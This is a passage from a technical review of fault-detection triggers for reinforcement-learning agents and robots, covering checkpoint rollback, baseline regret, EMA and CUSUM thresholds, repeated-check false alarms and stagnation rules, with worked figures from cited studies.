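where ε is the tolerated error in each estimate, T is the number of updates and p is the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − p, no update accepted by Lookback then lowers the true return by more than 2ε. For 10 updates, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 5% of B, each policy needs about 1,200 test episodes.

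The main experiments had 10 rounds of training and used 5 test episodes per policy. With 5 episodes, the formula allows a loss larger than B, so it guarantees nothing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the formula is a worst case and that real returns varied much less. Even so, they tested a comparison of two noisy averages, not a rule that accepts only confident improvements.

The results were mixed. Across eight tasks and three learning algorithms, agents in the best cases reached near-final performance up to 1.5 times faster and had up to 1.75 times less variance. On HalfCheetah, Mix-up raised the final return of the algorithm DDPG from 576 to 1,138 but lowered PPO's from 97 to −1,004. On BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot walks on uneven ground, TRPO earned 105 without the checks and less than zero with any of the three rules. The small number of test episodes may partly explain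 the poor results. In a separate experiment on one task, 50 to 100 episodes worked best, while 10 to 20 made learning unstable and 200 made it slow.

#### Rollback in recent training systems

Some training systems from 2026 restore more than the parameters when they return to an earlier checkpoint. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a language model trained with a series of extra reward signals. When the system retires a signal, it restores the highest-scoring checkpoint along with the optimizer state and step counter. It also carries the stored score into the next phase, including any luck in that score. *AutoRL* (2026), a system of AI agents that runs reinforcement learning experiments, cuts its active history back to the restored checkpoint and stores the abandoned part separately. When a learning agent is rolled back, its gate should likewise reset the EMA and reference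 level to their values at the checkpoint. Otherwise, rewards from the discarded policy will distort both.

The highest-scoring checkpoint may not be the best one. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), the robot policy that scored highest during selection succeeded in 24 of 36 trials. On 36 new layouts it succeeded in 18, while the checkpoints before and after it succeeded in 20 and 21. Luck could explain some of this, but the selection trials also reused layouts from the training recordings, which probably raised the policy's score. *BuggyMLE* (2026) reports that long training eventually reduced performance on held-out tasks (tasks the agent had not trained on) under all three of its training schedules. The reference level for a learning agent should therefore come from held-out tasks where possible.

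Reward can also be a late signal for rollback. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that an agent's behavior changed about 15 training steps before its reward collapsed. As a rule of thumb, it recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening as soon as the number of turns per episode exceeds about 1.5 times its baseline.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can help even when the policy hasn't collapsed. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning folding robot whose developer four times went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on all the data collected since. This removed habits the policy had settled into during continuous training. A test for falling reward would not have triggered any of these rollbacks.

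### Comparing with an existing controller

Sometimes a learning agent is meant to replace a controller that already works, such as the program that runs a set of traffic lights. The old controller's performance is then the obvious reference. Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, measure the agent's loss relative to it as

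baseline regret = expected sum of max(old controller's reward − agent's reward, 0)

over the steps of a run. Good steps do not cancel bad ones. If the old controller earns 5 points on each of two steps and the agent earns 4 and then 6, their totals are equal but the regret is 1.

In this method, both controllers propose an action at every step. The agent gets control only if it is fairly certain of its choice and that choice is close enough to the old controller's. The method judges closeness over several recent steps so that small deviations can't accumulate unnoticed. Otherwise the old controller acts, and the agent receives a made-up example in which its proposal earned less reward. So the agent begins by imitating the old controller and takes over gradually. The method uses reward to measure regret but not to decide which controller acts, so it can switch controllers before any reward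 is lost.

Dey and colleagues compared this method with agents that first imitated the old controller and then improved through standard methods, TRPO or PPO. Total regret fell from 60,744 to 2,863 on a moon-landing task, but only from 33,039 to 16,814 on a walking task. Almost all the regret in walking came after the agent had taken full control. On a small real car, 45 minutes of training cut the average lap time from 13.5 seconds with the old controller to 9.4 seconds. The method does not guarantee an upper limit on regret, and they argue that no such guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the environment.

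More recent work compares a controller with how well any controller could have done in the same conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) searches for network conditions in which a trained controller falls furthest below the best policy in a reference class. If the network is so degraded that every policy does badly, this gap, called regret, is small, and the controller is not at fault. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) compares a fixed baseline, designed for the nominal system, with one designed for the system as it actually is. Controllers designed around the second baseline did better, especially when the system was far from nominal.

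In the field, we rarely know how much reward the best controller could get with a particular set of weak motors, so a gate can rarely use that as its baseline. If it uses the nominal baseline instead, the shortfall includes both loss that a correction could recover and loss that nothing could, and the gate opens for either.

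## Setting the drop threshold: fast detection against false alarms

The designer must set the drop threshold, δ, which is how far the EMA may fall below the gate's reference level before the trigger fires. A small δ lets the trigger react quickly to faults, but also makes it fire when reward drops by chance. Raising δ makes these false alarms rarer, but the trigger then reacts later and can miss small faults.

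### How long a fault takes to cross the threshold

Ignoring noise for the moment, suppose a fault lowers the mean reward by D points and keeps it there. After n steps the EMA has fallen by D × (1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the detection delay, the number of steps between the start of the fault and the firing of the trigger:

n = ln(1 − δ/D) / ln(1 − ρ)

The trigger fires at the next whole step. If D is no larger than δ, the formula has no solution because the EMA levels off before falling far enough.

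The robot from the earlier examples averages 5 points a step with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault lowers that average by 1 point. With independent rewards and ρ = 0.1, a threshold of three standard deviations of the EMA is 0.69 points, and the detection delay is 12 steps. With the same threshold, the delay is about 4 steps for a fault that lowers the average by 2 points and 24 steps for one that lowers it by 0.75.

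Correlated rewards make this threshold unreliable. With the earlier correlation of φ = 0.9, the EMA's standard deviation is 0.71, and a healthy robot's EMA is more than 0.69 below its mean about 16% of the time, so the gate would keep opening when nothing is wrong. Setting the threshold at three standard deviations would put it 2.12 below the mean, more than twice the drop the fault causes. The damaged robot's EMA would then be below the alarm level only when noise carried it there, about 6% of the time.

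More smoothing solves the problem, but slowly. In this table, φ is 0.9 and the threshold is always three standard deviations of the EMA.

| ρ | Threshold δ | Delay for a one-point fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 2.12 | no crossing |
| 0.020 | 1.20 | no crossing |
| 0.012 | 0.96 | 272 steps |
| 0.010 | 0.89 | 216 steps |
| 0.007 | 0.75 | 198 steps |
| 0.005 | 0.64 | 204 steps |
| 0.002 | 0.41 | 264 steps |

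No choice of ρ brings the delay much below 200 steps, compared with 12 when rewards are independent. This is because, at φ = 0.9, a long average needs about 19 rewards to provide as much information as one independent reward. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names noise as the key limitation of monitoring reward. It cites Salkham and Cahill, who used moving averages of reward to detect changes in traffic.

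### Average run length

Noise can make the EMA cross the threshold early, late, or when nothing is wrong. Statisticians therefore describe a trigger by its average run length, the average number of steps before it fires. The average run length should be long in normal operation and short after a fault.

*EWMACHART Statement*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, lists average run lengths for moving-average charts with independent, normally distributed data. These are its values for ρ = 0.1, converted to the robot's units:

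| Threshold, in standard deviations of the EMA | δ | Steps to a false alarm | Steps to detect a one-point fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.46 | 73 | 6.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.57 | 223 | 8.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.69 | 842 | 11.4 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | 4,106 | 14.8 |

When rewards are independent, a cautious threshold adds little delay for the false alarms it prevents. Each half standard deviation increase in the threshold lengthens the delay by two to three and a half steps but multiplies the time to a false alarm by three to five.

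The table describes charts that signal a change in either direction. A gate responds only to drops, so it gives about half as many false alarms, or roughly one every 1,700 steps at three standard deviations. Lucas and Saccucci showed that a healthy process has nearly the same chance of a false alarm at every step, apart from the first few. A healthy episode of 1,000 steps would therefore have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Even with an average run length of 10,000 steps, the chance is almost 10% in the first 1,000. The SAS manual passes on a similar warning that a long average run length does not guarantee a low risk of an early false signal.

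Noise also lets the trigger catch faults smaller than δ, which it would otherwise miss. A half-point fault would lower a noise-free EMA only to 4.5, which is above the alarm level of 4.31. Random dips in the real EMA can take it below that level, and the SAS table gives an average delay of 37 steps.

How much to smooth depends on the size of the fault. Lucas and Saccucci adjusted the threshold for each smoothing factor so that a healthy process always ran for an average of 500 steps before a false alarm. They then calculated the average delay for different drops, measured here in standard deviations of a single reward:

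| Drop in mean reward | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1 | 106 | 150 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 41.8 | 55.4 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Heavy smoothing detects small faults much sooner and large ones only a step or two later. Lucas and Saccucci recommend first choosing the shortest acceptable time between false alarms and the size of fault that the chart must detect quickly. The designer then looks up the value of ρ with the shortest delay for that fault and checks how it performs on faults of other sizes. The best values they found were 0.05 for a drop of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for a drop of one, and about 0.36 for a drop of two.

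### The cumulative-sum test

Page's cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, adds up shortfalls instead of averaging rewards. For a robot that normally earns 5 points a step, the update is

new sum = max(0, old sum + 5 − reward − k)

and the trigger fires when the sum exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, a reward below 4.5 raises the sum and a reward above 4.5 lowers it, but never below zero. After a one-point fault the sum rises by an average of 0.5 a step, so it reaches a limit of h = 5 in about 10 steps.

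Lucas and Saccucci compared CUSUM with an EMA that had the same average time to a false alarm, 465 steps. The EMA took 10.1 steps to detect a drop of one standard deviation, and CUSUM took 10.4. For a drop of half a standard deviation, the EMA took 33.3 steps and CUSUM took 38.0.

CUSUM has an advantage when a fault follows a run of rewards that were high by chance. If the EMA is near its upper limit when the fault begins, it has further to fall, and its average delay rises to 13.3 steps. High rewards cannot push the CUSUM sum below zero, so its average delay is at most 10.4 steps.

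CUSUM is known to be optimal under a worst-case criterion. Among all tests with at least a given average time to a false alarm, the best is the one with the shortest average delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the worst history. Moustakides, in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, credits this criterion to Lorden, who showed in 1971 that CUSUM is optimal asymptotically, as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is optimal even when false alarms are not very rare.

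The assumptions are strict. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, states them in a second proof: the observations are independent, all those before the change follow one distribution, and all those after it follow another. The optimal test also has to know both distributions, because what it adds up is the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is after the change than before. For normal rewards whose mean drops by D, that logarithm is

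(D / σ²) × (normal mean − reward − D/2)

This is why k should be half the drop. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), a review of the field when the distributions are known, describes three other ways to define the best test, so which test is optimal depends on the definition used.

Few of these conditions hold for a weakened robot. The designer rarely knows D in advance, and if the real drop is smaller than k, the sum keeps drifting back to zero. Correlated rewards degrade CUSUM about as much as they degrade the EMA. By a standard approximation, h must grow in proportion to the variance of long sums of rewards, which at φ = 0.9 is 19 times what it would be for uncorrelated rewards. That raises h from 5 to about 95 and the delay from 10 steps to about 190.

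CUSUM may still be the better choice for slow wear. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of change detectors for reinforcement learning, includes a test in which a robot's dynamics change steadily over 200 steps, as they might when a joint loses lubricant. Early in the change, the data look almost normal, so a detector that looks for single unusual readings finds nothing. According to the benchmark's description, this kind of change favors CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations.

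### Why repeated checks add up

A threshold that seems strict for one check may be lax for a thousand. If each of m independent checks has a chance α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

The HalfCheetah system described earlier checks performance every 20 steps, or 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. At α = 5%, the chance of a false alarm in an episode would be 92%. At three standard deviations, α is 0.13%, which gives a 6.5% chance per episode and 74% over 20 episodes. These figures treat the checks as independent, which is a fair approximation because, with independent rewards and ρ = 0.1, EMA values 20 steps apart have a correlation of 0.12. Checking at every step would raise the chance of a false alarm in an episode from 6.5% to about 45%, but could detect a drop up to 19 steps sooner.

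The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Allowing a 5% chance of any false alarm over 1,000 checks means allowing 0.005% for each, which puts the threshold at 3.9 standard deviations. This works well when the checks are nearly independent. Greenberg and Mannor point out that the correction is far too conservative when the checks share most of their data, so the system loses more sensitivity than it needs to in order to stay within the permitted rate.

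Repeated checks also complicate Hafez and colleagues' comparison between reward and a four-channel monitor. Both monitors averaged their signals over 300-step windows and raised an alarm if a single window crossed the three-standard-deviation limit in either direction. About 36 episodes followed the start of each disturbance, enough for 120 separate windows. If the averages were normally distributed and independent, an undisturbed signal would cross a limit in about 28% of trials, and at least one of four independent signals would do so in about 73%.

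The four signals are related, so the second figure is probably too high. Each signal alone detected 69% to 73% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for reward, so the number of signals does not explain the whole gap. But Hafez and colleagues did not measure false alarms on separate healthy recordings, and some of the detections, both by reward and by the four signals, may have been due to chance.

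A low false-alarm rate on one task does not guarantee a low rate on another. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) compared triggers that call for a repair session when a program's performance seems to have changed. In ten-day runs of the video game Seaquest in which nothing changed, three triggers called for an unnecessary session in 40%, 25% and 5% of runs. None of the three did so in a task that involves adjusting computing capacity to demand.

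### A test for correlated rewards

To calculate the weights for their test, Greenberg and Mannor estimate a covariance matrix Σ from the healthy recordings. Σ contains the variance of the reward at each point of an episode and the covariance between the rewards at every pair of points. The weight of each point is the sum of the corresponding row of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix. The test raises an alarm if the weighted sum of the rewards is too low.

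Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a fault lowers both by 1 point. The weights are 1 and 1/9. The plain sum of the rewards falls by 2, but its standard deviation is 3.16, so the fault shifts it by only 0.63 standard deviations. The fault shifts the weighted sum by 1.05 standard deviations. A test on the plain sum would need 2.8 times as many episodes to detect the fault as reliably.

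Using the first reward alone gives a shift of 1.00, which is also larger than the shift from the plain sum of both. Extra data can therefore make a simple average less sensitive, as the noisy later parts of HalfCheetah episodes did.

Greenberg and Mannor proved that when the rewards are jointly normal and a fault lowers all of them equally, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fault more often than the weighted test. Without normality, the weighted test is still at least as sensitive as the plain mean when it covers many episodes.

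Many faults affect only part of an episode, so they also designed a partial test, which looks for the loss in the worst 90% of time steps. A third version, the mixed test, runs the partial test alongside two standard tests, the plain mean and Hotelling's test. Hotelling's test looks for a change in any direction in a set of correlated averages.

#### Setting the threshold with whole episodes

To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor simulate the entire monitoring process on healthy data. For HalfCheetah, the procedure is as follows:

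1. Pick 100 healthy episodes at random, allowing repeats, and join them into one long run. The first 50 supply the history that the test needs, and the other 50 represent normal operation.
2. Run the monitor over the second half. It tests the rewards 40 times per episode, each time looking back over the last 5 episodes and the last 50, which makes 4,000 tests in all.
3. Record the smallest p-value from those tests. A p-value is the chance of a result at least that low when nothing is wrong.
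4. Repeat many times, and choose the threshold that only 5% of the smallest p-values fall below.

Keeping episodes whole preserves the correlations within them, and simulating every check accounts for the extra false alarms from repeated testing. The procedure needs no formula for either, but it assumes that episodes are independent, so it would underestimate false alarms if, for example, all the episodes on a hot day went slightly worse.

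A p-value computed from B simulated samples cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). If the threshold equals that minimum, the alarm can never go off. Using more samples or permitting more false alarms fixes this.

In the experiments, all the tests had false-alarm rates close to the target of 5% per 50 HalfCheetah episodes. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, that means one about every 975 episodes, or nearly a million steps. The simulation took about 30 minutes per test on one processor core, and it has to run only once, before deployment.

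A designer could set δ for an EMA gate in the same way. They would join random healthy episodes into long runs, compute the EMA and the reference level for each run, and record the deepest drop below the reference. They would then set δ to the depth that only 5% of the runs exceed. For a robot with rewards as correlated as HalfCheetah's, this is much safer than multiplying a standard deviation by three.

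#### What the test detected and what it missed

Greenberg and Mannor tested trained agents on HalfCheetah, Pendulum and Humanoid (a simulated person that must walk without falling). They changed gravity, body mass, limb length or the penalty for using motor force, and ran each monitor 100 times per change. The comparison was fair to CUSUM because they scaled each reward by its normal standard deviation at that point in the episode and set the limit with the same simulation.

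The weighted test, which succeeded with Pendulum's motor penalty, also succeeded in the other two environments. The new tests detected every increase in all 100 runs, usually within a few episodes, while the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test had very poor detection rates. The new tests also detected random noise in Pendulum's motor commands every time.

The 5-episode lookback window quickly detected a 30% rise in the motor penalty in HalfCheetah. A 10% rise was too small to show up in 5 episodes, and only the 50-episode window could detect it.

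The weighted test can also fail badly. When Greenberg and Mannor made Pendulum's pole longer, some rewards fell, but the few with most of the weight rose slightly, so the weighted total did not show the damage. The partial test handled a milder version of this problem, stronger gravity in HalfCheetah, but not the extreme weights in Pendulum. Only the mixed test performed reasonably in every scenario, though it was a little less sensitive than the best single test in each.

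These results are strong evidence against applying a plain average to rewards whose noise varies this much, but they are less informative about detection speed. The test can raise an alarm mid-episode, but "a few episodes" of HalfCheetah is still a few thousand steps, and a gate should ideally respond within one episode. The test is slower partly because its false-alarm target is hundreds of times stricter than that of a three-standard-deviation EMA with independent rewards.

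### Recent ways to set the threshold

Many recent robot monitors set the threshold from successful episodes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) computes a failure score from a policy's internal signals and sets the threshold so that a small, fixed share of successful episodes would cross it. It raises an alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row, so a single noisy frame can't trigger one. The same rule would prevent fewer false alarms with an EMA with ρ = 0.1, because each value gives 90% of its weight to the previous one, so a false crossing often lasts several steps.

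A threshold based on old recordings may stop fitting as conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates its robot monitor's threshold after deployment, but only after successful episodes, with a target of 10% false alarms. In one set of tests, this gave false alarms in 8.2% of successful episodes and flagged 94.1% of failing ones. Updating after every episode cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29.4% of failures. The failures' high scores probably raised the threshold until most failures no longer exceeded it, much as a rolling baseline adapts to a fault. The method therefore needs a reliable way to tell which episodes succeeded.

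Calibration also requires enough episodes. On a real robot, the developers had five calibration runs, too few to set a threshold for a 10% target, so they used a 50% target and did not report the alarm's false-alarm rate.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on false alarms that holds however often the system checks. Their monitor tests a safety certificate, which assigns each state a danger score that should not rise on average. In effect, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets part of it that the score will rise. If the certificate is valid, these bets do not make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the monitor raises an alarm at that level. More generally, an alarm level of 1/α limits the chance of a false alarm in an episode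 to α.

A reward monitor could use the same method by betting that rewards will fall below the baseline. But if rewards are correlated, betting on single steps would break the guarantee. After a run of bad luck, a healthy robot's next reward is also likely to be low, so the bets would make money even though nothing is wrong. Betting on the returns of whole episodes avoids this if the episodes are independent, but it responds more slowly.

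Cao and colleagues also vary the alarm level over an episode of known length. If the level starts high and comes down to 1/α by the end, the guarantee still holds. A schedule can instead favor early detection, but its limit on false alarms is generally higher.

### A threshold that changes during the episode

Some signals look bad at the start of every episode even when nothing is wrong, so a fixed threshold would cause a false alarm each time. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, deal with this by making the trigger very tolerant at first. They monitor robot arms with a learned progress score instead of reward. The score runs from −1, when the policy is about to complete the task, to +1, when it is making no progress, so the trigger fires when the score is too high.

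Five neural networks estimate the score from camera images and the arm's position. The system averages the five estimates and then averages the result over the last three frames. The trigger fires when this average exceeds

threshold = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 60) / 10))

where t is the frame number. The threshold is 0.998 at the first frame, 0.5 at frame 60 and below 0.01 by frame 120. Since the score can't exceed 1, the trigger hardly ever fires in the first few dozen frames. This gives the arm about three seconds to leave its starting position, where the score is high even in episodes that will succeed.

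This is the opposite of the tighter early limits recommended for control charts. The right choice depends on how the signal behaves in healthy episodes. A gate that compares rewards with a profile of the episode would not need a schedule for this purpose.

When the trigger fires, a planner uses a learned model of the robot's surroundings to search for a short sequence of actions that should lower the score. It carries out the first few and returns control to the policy. The main test used ten simulated tabletop tasks and a vision-language-action model called π0.5. This model normally succeeds in 98.0% of trials, so Crosby and colleagues moved the arm's starting position and the objects until its success rate fell to 72.6%. Each trial ran once with the corrective layer and once without it, using the same start and random seed, so any difference in outcome came from the interventions.

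Over 3,000 pairs of trials, the success rate rose to 81.5%. The layer turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. The trigger fired in 94% of the episodes that would have failed without the layer and in 16% of those that would have succeeded. Because successes were more common even without the layer, that 16% is about 350 of the roughly 1,120 episodes in which the trigger fired.

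Crosby and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor one at a time, using 100 trials on each of four tasks. The complete system succeeded in 82.3% of these trials, compared with 67.8% for the policy alone.

| Change to the monitor | Success rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of zero instead of the schedule | 73.8% | −8.5 |
| One network instead of five | 74.0% | −8.3 |
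| Two networks instead of five | 77.8% | −4.5 |
| No averaging over frames | 78.0% | −4.3 |

With 400 trials per version, a difference of 4.3 points could be partly luck, but 8.5 points is harder to explain that way. The average also hides differences between tasks. On a task that involved opening a drawer and placing a bowl inside, the version with the fixed threshold succeeded in 50% of trials, compared with 56% for the policy alone. On another, it succeeded in 93%, compared with 89% for the complete system. All the tasks used the same schedule, so a separate schedule fitted to each task's successful episodes might do better.

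The gain from averaging five networks is also relevant to reward gates, because averaging several estimates of the same moment reduces noise without the delay that averaging over time adds. A robot could do this by averaging readings from two or more independent speed sensors.

A real robot arm opening a cloth lunchbox succeeded in 40% of 120 trials with the policy alone and in 60% of 50 trials with the corrective layer. The trigger did not fire in 16 of those 50 trials, and all 16 succeeded. It fired in the other 34, of which 14 succeeded. Every failure therefore came after at least one alarm, so a more sensitive threshold would have helped little in this task.

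## Detecting stagnation: when a lack of improvement triggers correction

The drop test can miss an agent that is stuck but not getting worse. Suppose a robot arm earns more reward the closer it brings a peg to a hole, and the peg jams against the rim. The reward stops rising but doesn't fall, so the EMA stays above the alarm level while the arm keeps pushing.

The stagnation rule from the gate's loop can catch this. It resets a clock to zero whenever the EMA sets a new best, and it triggers correction when the clock reaches the stagnation horizon, H. The rule needs no recordings of healthy performance, so it also works for an arm that was jammed from the start.

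### Why a healthy agent looks stagnant

A runner already at full speed can't be expected to improve, but the timer still counts the time without improvement. How often would it reach its limit and trigger a correction when nothing is wrong?

Suppose the system has seen n values of the average and H more arrive. If the values are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the highest of all n + H values is equally likely to be in any position. There is no new best among the last H values exactly when the highest is one of the first n. The chance of that is

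n / (n + H)

For n = 1,000 and H = 100, this is 91%.

| Steps so far (n) | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

No fixed horizon solves the problem, because the horizon required to bring the chance down to 5% keeps growing with n. After 1,000 steps, H would have to be 19,000. Jayasinghe and colleagues' robot experiments used H = 100. Even if the system cleared its memory at the start of every 1,000-step episode, a clock with that setting would be past its limit for about two thirds of the episode.

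Statisticians call a new best a record. The review *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) explains that the chance that the latest value is a record does not depend on the shape of the distribution. *Modeling record-breaking stock prices* (Wergen, 2013) shows that the expected number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. A thousand values contain about 7.5 records on average, and the next 9,000 add only 2.3 more.

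Successive EMA values share past rewards, so they are not strictly exchangeable, but the formula is still a good approximation over long stretches. Samorodnitsky and Shen (2011), in *Distribution of the supremum location of stationary processes*, proved that if widely separated values are nearly independent, the position of the maximum approaches a uniform distribution as the interval grows. Wergen simulated the kind of series that an EMA of independent rewards produces and expects the chance of a new record to fall in proportion to 1/n, although this pattern takes longer to appear with heavy smoothing.

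The best-so-far bias also makes it hard to stop the correction. If a correction brings a damaged robot back to its normal reward, the EMA may still be well below an old lucky peak. The clock then never resets, and the gate stays open.

### Making the rule usable

One fix is to also require performance below the baseline, by resetting the clock whenever the EMA returns to the baseline. The trigger then fires only after H consecutive steps below it. This works better than checking the baseline only when the clock runs out, which helps little because a healthy robot's EMA is below its mean half the time. With ρ = 0.1 and independent, normally distributed rewards, a healthy EMA crosses its mean every 7 steps on average, so 100 consecutive steps below the baseline are strong evidence of a fault. With the earlier correlation of φ = 0.9, it crosses only about every 30 steps, so the same run is weaker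 evidence.

This version can catch a small, lasting loss even when noisy rewards require a wide drop threshold. For example, if rewards are independent, the robot's EMA returns to 5 only about 1.5% of the time under the half-point fault from the last section.

Another fix is to monitor something that should keep rising, such as the share of the task completed, and require a minimum rate of progress. This helps because, as Wergen describes, the number of records set by a random walk with a steady upward drift grows in proportion to time rather than to its logarithm. Requiring each new best to beat the old one by some margin makes the problem worse in steady operation, because the clock resets even less often.

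The clock should also stop when the task is finished. An arm that has placed its object will make no more progress, and correcting it could undo the result. Monitors that detect repetition have the same problem. *STEP* (2026) describes a robot controller that checks whether successive commands are almost identical. If they are, it rescales the commands and adds a random disturbance to free the robot from friction. But a robot that has finished its task may also hold still, which would produce the same repeated commands.

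*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) tests a monitor for language-model agents that treats repetitive messages as stagnation only if the model is also uncertain about what it is writing. If uncertainty is low, the monitor treats the repetition as convergence on an answer.

### UniIntervene: a trigger based on expected progress

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires a minimum rate of progress but makes an allowance for finished work. Robot arms are trained by reinforcement learning while a person watches and takes over when an arm gets stuck. The system is meant to do most of the watching and taking over instead. The base policy is still learning, but the trigger would work the same way with a frozen one.

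1. A neural network estimates progress, V, from camera images and the written instruction. In training, V rises evenly from 0 to 1 over each successful episode and stays at 0 throughout each failed one. On held-out recordings of insertion tasks, the network's average estimate was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures.

2. At each step, the system subtracts the latest gain in V from an expected gain of 0.005. The result is the shortfall. At exactly the expected rate, a task would take 200 steps.

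3. It adds up the shortfalls over the last eight steps, giving each one 0.9 times the weight of the next more recent one.

4. It multiplies the sum by 1 − V, the progress remaining, so that the result shrinks as the task nears completion. The full formula is

   risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − gain i steps ago), for i = 0 to 7

5. A second network learns to predict this risk from recent values of V and a forecast of what the camera will see next. A standard function converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1, and the trigger fires at 0.5 or above.

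6. The system then searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation that led to a high value of V. A recovery policy takes over for eight steps to move the arm towards that better state. The person can still step in if this fails.

The shortfalls in the formula can be negative, so fast steps cancel slow ones. Suppose V makes no progress for several steps, jumps by 0.04, and then stops changing. The jump keeps the trigger from firing for four steps. The trigger fires on the fifth, when the jump's weight has fallen too far to offset the lack of progress. If the formula counted only positive shortfalls, the risk could never be negative. The function gives a score of 0.5 for a risk of zero, so the trigger would fire at every step.

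The factor 1 − V therefore makes little difference to the decision, because it changes the size of the risk but not its sign, and the sign determines whether the score reaches 0.5. With exact predictions, the trigger would fire unless V was at least about 0.028 above a weighted average of its previous eight values, however close the task was to completion.

At V = 0.2, an arm making no progress has a score of 0.506, while one gaining 0.02 a step has a score of 0.483, so a small error in the predicted risk could change the decision. The appendix also describes an output trained directly on examples of decline, plateaus and sudden drops, but it does not explain how that output combines with the risk score. The real trigger may therefore behave differently from the formula.

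#### Results on real robots

Deng and colleagues tested the system on five tasks: picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They compared it with HiL-SERL, a training method in which a person decides when to intervene.

| Task | Success, HiL-SERL | Success, UniIntervene | Human control, HiL-SERL | Human control, UniIntervene |
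|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick eggplant | 90% | 95% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Insert tube | 60% | 70% | 30.2% | 15.8% |
| Insert memory module | 85% | 95% | 32.3% | 12.1% |
| Wipe whiteboard | 85% | 90% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
| Fold towel | 85% | 90% | 49.8% | 24.1% |
| Average | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |

Human control is the share of training steps during which the person was operating the robot, measured over three training runs. It fell by about half or more on every task, which is a stronger result than the gain in success rates. Each task was evaluated on only 20 episodes and gained just one or two successes. The overall difference, 88 successes in 100 episodes against 81, could easily be luck.

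A third method, which intervened when it predicted a failure, averaged 77% success and 24.6% human control. Its failure predictor did badly on tasks such as inserting the memory module, where a near miss looks almost the same as a success. The comparison favors monitoring progress over waiting for visible failure, but the methods also used different recovery policies.

Removing the temporal trigger tests its contribution more directly. On the eggplant and memory-module tasks, success fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of only four episodes out of 40. Human control rose from 11.1% to 16.9%, and the trigger's F1 score, which combines its rates of missed and false alarms, fell from 0.882 to 0.832. The correct answers used to calculate F1 came from rules applied to the same estimates of V, so the score measures agreement with those rules, not whether the robot needed help.

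Removing the memory of recovery targets also cut success to 85% but left the F1 score at 0.882, so an accurate trigger is not enough if the correction it starts is poor.

### Patience rules

Machine learning has long used stagnation clocks during training, where they are called patience rules. A common one lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. *ReduceLROnPlateau*, in the widely used software library PyTorch, monitors a measure such as the error on test examples after each epoch, or pass through the training data. By default, it divides the learning rate by ten after eleven epochs in a row without improvement. An improvement counts only if it beats the previous best by at least 0.01%.

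After 100 epochs of steady but noisy results, the record calculation again gives a 91% chance of no new best in the next ten. Here the rule works as intended, because a model that has stopped improving often benefits from smaller updates, whether or not anything is wrong. A corrective layer should do nothing when a healthy agent levels off, so counting the time since the last best result is much less suitable for it.

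A gate could usefully copy the PyTorch rule's optional cooldown, which pauses the count for a set number of epochs after each change. This would give a correction time to work before the count resumes.

#### Does a long wait predict failure?

Lin, Ramani and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested the idea behind patience rules on systems in which a language model repeatedly proposes solutions and a program scores them. Across 928 runs, they measured how often a run that had gone k attempts without improvement found a better solution in the next k/3 attempts.

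Lin and colleagues compared the results with the "rule of three". After k failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is about 3/k. At that limit, the chance of at least one improvement in the next k/3 attempts is 63%. The observed rates of improvement were typically below 15% and fell to around 4% after long streaks of failures. They conclude that runs get stuck more firmly than the rule allows.

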